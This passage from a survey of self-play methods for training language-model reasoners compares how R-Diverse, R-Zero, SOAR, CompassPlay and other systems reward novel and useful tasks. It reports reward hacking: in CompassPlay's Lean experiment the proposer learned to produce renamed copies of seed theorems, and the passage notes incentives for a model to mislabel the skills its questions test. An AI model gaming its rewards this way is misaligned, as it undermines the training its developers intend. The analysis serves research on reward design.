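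The translation did not slow down training. A round took about six hours on eight processors, compared with seven and a half for R-Zero. Part of the saving came from other improvements to the code, but R-Zero's comparison of every pair of questions by BLEU had also been slow.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise. A request to interpret a poem or settle a dispute between neighbours has no obvious equivalent in Python. Even mathematical proofs fit awkwardly, because the program only checks whether the statement to be proved is true. Two theorems that need quite different arguments could therefore produce similar programs.

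### What R-Diverse achieved

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for five rounds and averaged its scores on seven mathematics tests. Before training, the average was 42.6.

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| R-Diverse | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse without the code comparison | 50.5 |
| R-Diverse without the memory component | 49.6 |
| R-Zero at its peak, after three rounds | 49.1 |
| R-Zero after five rounds | 42.9 |

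R-Diverse improved in every round, while R-Zero finished close to its starting score. Removing the memory component lowered R-Diverse's score by 2.97 points, and removing the code comparison lowered it by 2.09. Part of the memory's benefit came from reusing old questions to train the solver, since removing only that feature lowered the score by 1.41 points. With either component alone, the model still scored above R-Zero's peak, which suggests that their benefits partly overlap.

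The larger Qwen3-8B gained less from the method. It reached 56.5 with R-Diverse, while R-Zero peaked at 54.7 and fell to 53.1.

The differences between versions of R-Diverse are less certain than the gap with R-Zero. Li and colleagues give a single score for each version, and some of the tests are noisy. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, Qwen3-4B's score dropped from 11.7 in the first round to 2.2 in the second, then rose to 16.0 by the fourth. A swing of 13.8 points on one test changes the average of seven by about 2 points, roughly the amount attributed to the code comparison. R-Zero's fall of more than 6 points is harder to explain as noise.

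The penalties apparently did not stop the proposer from writing questions of the right difficulty. In each round, the solver from the previous round correctly answered between 47% and 51% of a sample of new questions. The questions also became harder, since the solver from the first round correctly answered 55% of the first round's questions but only 41% of the fifth's.

To measure repetition separately, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones in the memory. It judged 71% of R-Zero's questions to be repeats early in training and 84% at the end. For R-Diverse, the share fell from 59% to 53%, even though the growing memory offered more possible matches each round.

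More than half of R-Diverse's questions were therefore still repeats by this strict standard. GPT-4o was instructed to call two questions duplicates if they used the same core technique, such as modular arithmetic, and to favour "duplicate" when in doubt. Many pairs that share a technique would not be trivial variants of each other.

GPT-4o may also have missed some repeats. The system used the code embeddings to find the three questions for comparison, and R-Diverse had trained its proposer to score as different on those same embeddings. If the proposer had learned to write a variant with an unusual program, the search might not have retrieved the original, and GPT-4o would not have seen the match. A search with an unrelated embedding model would have been a better test.

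### Rewarding rare kinds of question

Several systems reward questions of a rare kind, which avoids comparing each question with every earlier one. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) divides an embedding space into clusters before training and assigns each new question to the nearest one. It keeps a running count $n_c$ for each cluster $c$ and updates it after every batch:

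$$n_c \leftarrow \gamma\, n_c + (1 - \gamma)\, m_c$$

Here $m_c$ is the number of questions from the batch that fall into the cluster, and $\gamma$ determines how slowly the count fades. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cluster that receives no new questions loses 10% of its count per batch. The proposer gets a higher reward for questions in clusters with low counts. Solver agreement between 0.5 and 0.9 acts as a minimal criterion, and questions outside this range get no reward.

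With a fading count, unlike with R-Diverse's permanent memory, a neglected kind of question becomes rewarding again after a while. This could help a solver that has forgotten how to answer such questions, but it could also bring back the cycling between familiar kinds that Li and colleagues observed in R-Zero.

*RISE* (2026) uses skills instead of embeddings. It trains models that answer questions about images, and its proposer tended to drift towards skills that earned reward easily, such as counting. The system counts how often each of six skills has appeared recently. If $n_k$ is the count for skill $k$ and $\bar n$ is the average over all skills, a question receives the bonus

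$$b(k) = \max\left(\frac{\bar n - n_k}{\bar n},\; 0\right)$$

If skills have appeared 50 times on average, a skill that has appeared 20 times earns a bonus of 0.6, and one that has appeared 80 times earns none. The bonus depends on the skill the proposer declares. In ACES, simple puzzles with impressive descriptions misled the labelling model even though no reward encouraged them. A proposer that earns a bonus for declaring a rare skill has a stronger incentive to mislabel its questions.

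In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), the proposer earns less reward for a question that resembles recent ones, and none for a question that is too repetitive. An exact copy of a recent question would then earn 0, whereas in R-Diverse it can still earn about 0.20. The cutoff makes the penalty harder to outweigh, but it also makes errors in the similarity measure more harmful, because a new question wrongly judged too repetitive earns no reward.

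When *OpenSIR* (2025) left out such a reward, its questions clustered in a few narrow regions of the embedding space. With the reward, they spread beyond the areas covered by two standard collections of mathematics problems. This wider spread is encouraging, but changes of subject or style could account for part of it.

### Writing questions one at a time

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, give the proposer a reward of 1 if the solver's answers agree partly but not completely, and 0 otherwise. They include no reward for novelty, and argue that writing questions during training is enough to keep them varied.

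To test this, Chen and colleagues also had the model write 6,400 arithmetic questions in advance, 16 per request, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These questions were visibly less varied than those written one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them. They suspect that a model can't do much with an abstract instruction to be diverse or difficult, and benefits more from a reward that measures difficulty against the current solver.

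Another of their experiments makes this explanation less certain. They varied how often the proposer trained and measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

| Proposer training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Never | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Every five steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

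For multiplication, most of the improvement came with a proposer that was never trained on its own reward. However, the proposer and solver shared weights, so training the solver also changed the proposer. Questions written during training came from a model that kept changing, while the 6,400 questions written in advance all came from the same model. That difference and the separate prompts may each account for part of the added variety.

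Repetition is also unusually harmless in arithmetic, because a model that multiplies unreliably can benefit from practising the same operation with many different numbers. Early in training, the proposer wrote sums such as 563 + 247 − 189, and after 20 steps it had added powers, brackets and division. It is less clear that the approach would produce enough variety in word problems. R-Zero's proposer also writes its word problems afresh in each round, and it still repeats itself.

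### Human examples as anchors

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs*, Yu and colleagues add a small amount of human data to R-Zero. Before the proposer writes a question, the system shows it between zero and five examples, drawn at random from a pool of human questions. The examples steer the proposer towards different subjects from one request to the next. When it sees none, it works as in R-Zero and can explore freely. The pool contains about 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000.

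The method, called R-Few, keeps R-Zero's difficulty reward and repetition penalty. The variety and length of its questions stayed about the same throughout training, while R-Zero's questions became less varied and longer. The next table gives the average score over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
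| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |

R-Few's solver also trains directly on the human questions, which count for more than the generated ones, and on a selection of medium-difficulty questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from reliable answers, rather than from the anchors' effect on the proposer. A fairer test of the anchors would show them to the proposer but leave them out of the solver's training.

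Anchors can also limit novelty, because a proposer that is shown only existing questions may stay close to them. Yu and colleagues regard this closeness as useful because it prevents the questions from drifting into nonsense. They describe a term that would reward similarity to the human data, although it doesn't appear in their final reward formula. *D²Evo* (2026) adjusts the anchors during training, choosing real questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current solver. This keeps the examples relevant, but the range of the human collection still influences what the proposer is likely to write.

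Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, guide the proposer without questions written by people. Their system, DiagEvo, keeps R-Zero's reward, including its BLEU penalty, and adds a memory of the solver's mistakes. Another model compares a failed attempt with one that reached the most common answer, finds where the reasoning first diverged, and records the cause in general terms, such as forgetting to check when an inequality becomes an equality. The proposer then aims some questions at the recorded causes and writes the others freely.

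DiagEvo uses its memory to bring the proposer back to the solver's old weaknesses, rather than to push it away from old questions as R-Diverse does. DiagEvo stops targeting the cause of a mistake once the solver answers the related questions consistently, and returns to it if the mistake recurs. On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.3 with DiagEvo, 63.5 with R-Few using 1% of the human data, and 60.6 with R-Zero.

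DiagEvo also filters out questions whose two most common answers are nearly tied, so better answer keys contributed to the result. The result still shows that a proposer with R-Zero's weak repetition penalty can produce useful questions if something else directs it. The comparison did not include R-Diverse, and Wei and colleagues used a different set of tests, so the scores do not show which kind of memory works better.

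### Penalising probable questions

All these methods compare a question with something that already exists. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues instead propose penalising repetitions to which the model assigns a high probability, so that the proposer explores texts that its original training made unlikely.

They give no formula, but a simple version could score a question of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ by how surprising it is on average to the original model:

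$$\text{surprise}(q) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Rewarding surprise would require no archive, and it could discourage a stock question the first time the proposer wrote it. Novelty search can't do that, because a familiar idea counts as new until it enters the archive. But surprise alone would not prevent repetition. A proposer could earn the same bonus every time it repeated an improbable question, so the method would still need a record of earlier questions. Yu and colleagues do include a pool of earlier high-value attempts, mainly to stop the model from forgetting what it has learned.

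Improbable texts also include garbled sentences, odd names and arbitrary numbers. A model would likely assign a lower probability to a question about 8,317 rabbits than to one about 12, although both could require the same equations. This problem is more serious because Yu and colleagues intend the method for creative writing and scientific hypotheses, where no program can check whether a strange task makes sense.

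Yu and colleagues have not tested the proposal. Their experiment on variety compared ways of prompting models with example tasks and did not train a proposer to avoid probable questions.

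## Whether a new task is also worth learning from

A repetition penalty can make a proposer's tasks more varied without making them more useful. Suppose a solver is weak at geometry, and the proposer writes its first puzzle about calendars. The puzzle counts as new and may have a suitable solve rate, but practising it probably won't improve the solver's geometry much. Some researchers therefore reward tasks for how much they help the solver, and their experiments also show what novelty adds.

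### Training on tasks to see whether they help

The most direct way to find out whether tasks are worth learning from is to train on them. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, did this with a method called SOAR. They collected mathematics problems that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model then wrote sets of 64 questions with answers, and other copies trained on each set for ten steps. The reward for a set $X$ was the resulting gain in accuracy on a sample of the hard problems:

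$$R(X) = \text{accuracy after training on } X - \text{accuracy before}$$

If the solver gets 1 of 64 hard problems right before training and 3 afterwards, each question in the set receives a reward of $2/64 \approx 0.03$. The solver then normally returns to its earlier state, so the next sets start from the same point. The proposer never sees the hard problems.

SOAR worked where ordinary training had stalled. A solver trained only on hard competition problems from the MATH dataset solved 9.6% of unseen hard problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions to the training raised this by 9.3 percentage points.

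Sundaram and colleagues did not reward variety, but questions stayed varied when proposers were rewarded for the solver's progress. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct kinds of question in a sample. In samples of 128 questions, the untrained model scored 34.9, proposers rewarded for progress scored 32.0 and 34.7, and those rewarded for moderate difficulty scored only 10.8. One of the three proposers with the difficulty reward wrote questions that led to little or no progress.

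Rewarding progress may preserve variety because the reward goes to a whole set of questions, and 64 copies of one question would probably teach less than 64 different ones. The experiment suggests that variety can matter more than correct answers. A stronger model judged only 32.8% of the selected SOAR questions to have fully correct solutions, compared with 55% for the difficulty reward, yet the SOAR questions helped more. The experiment doesn't show that variety caused the better results, since changing the reward affected both.

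The main drawback is the amount of computation the trial training takes. *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR, and each step of proposer training required 16 short training runs. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), and each step produced only two to four different rewards for 256 questions. The reimplementation also made the solver worse, but it ran only once and differed from the original in five ways, so that result is weak evidence about SOAR itself.

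### Comparing gradients

*CompassPlay* estimates a task's value without training on it. The estimate uses the solver's loss, which is high when the solver assigns a low probability to a correct solution. The gradient of the loss has one number for each of the solver's parameters, showing how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss.

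Let $g$ be the gradient for a new task with a verified solution, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for a reference task that represents what the solver should learn. If the solver takes a small step of size $\eta$ on the new task, its loss on the reference task falls by approximately

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A task is therefore useful if training on it would move the solver in the same direction as training on the reference task.

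The product also grows with the length of $g$, so a task could score well just by having a large gradient. The reward therefore uses the cosine similarity, which ignores length:

$$r_{\cos} = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is $(3, 4)$. A task with gradient $(10, 0)$ has a dot product of 30 with the reference, and one with gradient $(4, 3)$ has a dot product of 24. Their cosines are 0.6 and 0.96, so the second task gets the higher reward. As in other systems, only tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails can earn this reward.

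The first test used Python tasks like those of Zhao and colleagues. The reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems, which the proposer never saw, and the solver trained only on programming. Over three runs of each method, rewarding alignment instead of difficulty raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on programming tests and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics tests. The mathematics result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Computing gradients slowed training, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, rewarding alignment led by about one point in programming and less than one in mathematics.

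### Copying the reference theorem

The second test, on theorem proving in Lean, went wrong. It used the 3,323 target theorems of Bailey and colleagues. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a related one. The reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the seed.

With this arrangement, the easiest way to match the reference was to repeat it. A renamed copy of the seed can have nearly the same proof, and therefore nearly the same gradient and an alignment close to 1. The solver may fail on a theorem it has proved before, so a copy could still meet the condition on the solve rate.

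Under the reward for learning value, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of the seed by iteration 75, meaning that their token Jaccard similarity to it (the share of the two texts' combined distinct tokens that appear in both) exceeded 0.8. Under the difficulty reward, the proportion of near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. The reward for learning value was meant to find useful tasks, but it had thus trained the proposer to produce trivial variants.

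The remedy was to multiply the alignment by a novelty factor, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity to the seed:

$$r = r_{\cos} \cdot (1 - J)$$

A near-copy with an alignment of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.95 earns $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, while a task with an alignment of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 earns $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Because the reward is a product, high alignment can't make up for copying, as it could in a weighted sum. But a new theorem whose gradient points away from the reference earns a negative reward, which is less than the 0 an exact copy earns.

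A separate check replaced the names of theorems and variables with standard ones, then compared each new theorem with its seed. If the two matched exactly, the new theorem was only a renaming of the seed.

| Proposer's reward | Iteration | Pure renamings | Similarity of at least 0.9 with standard names | Similarity above 0.8 with original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 39 | 77.5% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
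| Alignment × novelty | 40 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Difficulty | 39 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The novelty factor removed nearly all the copying, but the second row shows a weakness. At least 3% of the theorems were near-copies once their names were standardized, but had a similarity of 0.8 or less with their original names. More thorough rewording could avoid more of the penalty. For example, $a + b = b + a$ and $x + y = y + x$ share only the plus and equals signs out of six different tokens, so the factor would be 0.67. With an alignment of 0.9, this copy would earn 0.6, more than the original task above. Real Lean statements are longer and contain many symbols that renaming leaves unchanged, so the penalty is harder to avoid this way.

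The factor also compares a theorem only with its own seed, so it can miss a theorem that the proposer repeats for different seeds. The alignment score may not prevent this either, because it rates each theorem separately, whereas SOAR measures what a set teaches as a whole.

### Testing novelty and alignment separately

To find out which part of the reward helped, *CompassPlay* compares the combined reward with each factor alone. The last column shows how many more target theorems were solved than with the difficulty reward, averaged over checkpoints between iterations 15 and 115.

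| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Additional targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Novelty alone did worst, even though the theorems also had to meet the minimal criterion that the solver sometimes proves them. A theorem can be new and provable without helping the solver prove the ones that matter. Alignment alone did slightly better than the difficulty reward despite the copying, perhaps because the solver gains something from practising theorems it can only sometimes prove. In this experiment, novelty helped by correcting a reward that already favoured helpful tasks.

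These differences are small relative to 3,323 targets, and each method ran only once, so chance could account for a gap of ten or so theorems. The ranking fits the explanation but is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

The saving in computation looks larger, but it could vary a great deal in another run. The combined reward solved as many targets in 93 iterations (2,787 GPU-hours) as the difficulty reward did in 150 (4,652 GPU-hours), a reduction of 40%. In its remaining 57 iterations, the combined reward added only 21 targets, finishing with 2,031 against 2,010. When progress is this slow, solving a few more or fewer theorems can change the time needed to reach a given total by many iterations.

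The programming test improved on the difficulty reward without a novelty factor, and its proposer never saw the reference problems. SOAR also hides its hard problems from the proposer. If a designer can keep the reference problems out of the prompt, the proposer loses the easiest way to copy them, but it also has less information about what the solver needs.

### Asking a guide model what would help

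Bailey and colleagues show their proposer the target but use a language model, called the guide, to judge whether a new theorem would help to prove it. The guide gives a relevance score $q$ from 0 to 5 and a complexity score $c$ from 0 to 4, and sets $d$ to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and to 0 otherwise. Its overall score is

$$G = \max\bigl(0,\; q + (2 - c) + (1 - d)\bigr),$$

except that $G$ is 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is $G$ times the difficulty reward, with no reward for the easiest 30% of theorems in a batch. A simple, directly useful theorem with $q = 4$ and no unnecessary assumptions gets $G = 7$. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is $7 \times 0.75 = 5.25$, before the system rescales the rewards in the batch.

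Bailey and colleagues tell the proposer not to return the target with different names, and they instruct the guide to give such a copy a relevance of 0. Under the formula, a simple copy can still get 3 of the 8 points. But their targets are theorems that the solver has not yet proved, so a copy would usually have a solve rate of 0 and receive no reward. The Lean test of *CompassPlay* lacked this protection because its seeds were theorems that the solver had already proved.

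The guide does not compare new theorems with one another. Their variety comes mainly from the range of unsolved targets in the prompts. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the targets and the guide, the proposer wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than when it trained on the targets alone.

Removing only the guide produced the long statements of the form "A or B". The proposer also wrote more theorems that the solver could learn from, yet the solver proved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point benefit is modest, since they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. An untrained proposer did worse than one trained without the guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the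 untrained proposer wrote.

The guide's success also depended on people reading theorems from a long trial run and revising its instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The new rules discourage tangled "or" statements, but a proposer could later find another way to earn a high score. Bailey and colleagues, who made the revisions, expect that harder problems will require a guide that learns during training which theorems help.

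*G-Zero* (2026) estimates a question's value by how much a hint changes the solver's response. Its reward subtracts a penalty for hints longer than about 200 characters, because padding could change the response without helping. It also subtracts a BLEU penalty for repeated questions.

### How difficult a useful task should be

Even if the solve rate is a good guide to learning value, the evidence conflicts on which rate to target. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced the reward in Zhao and colleagues' system, $1 - s$, with R-Zero's, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's success probably came from other parts of R-Zero, though they tested only one system and two sizes of model.

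Their change directed the proposer towards easier tasks, but other experiments favour tasks that are easier still. *Question Begets Question* (2026) describes a system that creates new mathematics problems from existing ones. When the system started from problems that the model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, the model improved throughout training. When it started from problems solved in 1 to 7 attempts, performance peaked midway and then declined, and with a mixture of both, performance levelled off early. *OpenSIR* uses a target solve rate of 70%. The best difficulty probably depends on how the solver trains and how reliable the answers are, so no single solve rate can serve as a general measure of a task's value.

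Chae and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Entropy fell during training, and the new reward had little effect on it. The proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's, and Chae and colleagues suggest encouraging more diverse proposals to slow the overall decline. They did not test this, and higher entropy would not guarantee new kinds of task, because it can also come from varied wording.

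By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that their tasks became more diverse during training without any reward for diversity. The programs differed more in structure from reference programs, and their answers became rarer among earlier answers. Zhao and colleagues show the proposer earlier programs and ask for something different, which may explain why they did not see the collapse that Sundaram and colleagues saw under a similar difficulty reward. Zhao and colleagues' measures are also easier to satisfy, since a new number in the input can produce a rare answer without changing the work the task requires.

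### Which kinds of variety help a solver

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, tested more directly whether varied tasks make better training material. They drew datasets of differing variety from a large pool of machine-written problems, trained more than 300 models on them, and tested the models on unfamiliar problems. For mathematics, they compared datasets of the same size and ranked them by several measures of variety. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the ranking of the trained models by test results, where 1 is a perfect match.

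| Measure of variety | Rank correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.899 |
| Skills identified by a language model | 0.812 |
| Embeddings (Vendi score) | 0.754 |
| Pairs of neighbouring words | 0.736 |

The gradient measure applies the Vendi score to the gradients of problems and their solutions instead of to embeddings of the text. A dataset scores high if its problems would change a model in many directions. A model with half a billion parameters was enough to compute the measure.

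Another experiment shows why embeddings did worse. Jung and colleagues created one dataset from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people that influence a problem's setting. They created another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first dataset had more kinds of reasoning, and the second had more kinds of story. Models trained on 10,000 problems from the first scored 54.8 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 38.2 for models trained on the same number from the second. In line with the test results, the gradient measure of variety was higher for the first dataset, while the embedding measure was higher for the second.

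Jung and colleagues then used gradients to filter new problems, keeping only those whose gradients fell in sparsely filled regions. This resembles novelty search, with the gradient as the behaviour characterisation. Performance kept improving up to a million filtered problems, but levelled off at between 50,000 and 100,000 unfiltered ones. This is good evidence that novelty can help when it reflects what a model would learn from a task. But they did not train the generator to score well on this measure, so they did not test how easily a proposer could exploit it. A wrong solution might also have an unusual gradient, so answers need a separate check. They kept a mathematics problem only if at least two of three attempted solutions agreed.

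The novelty factor in *CompassPlay* could not simply compare gradients rather than shared words. The alignment reward is higher for theorems whose gradients resemble the seed's, so penalising the same resemblance would counteract it. A designer could instead compare each new task's gradient with those of earlier generated tasks, and use a hidden reference to judge the task's value.
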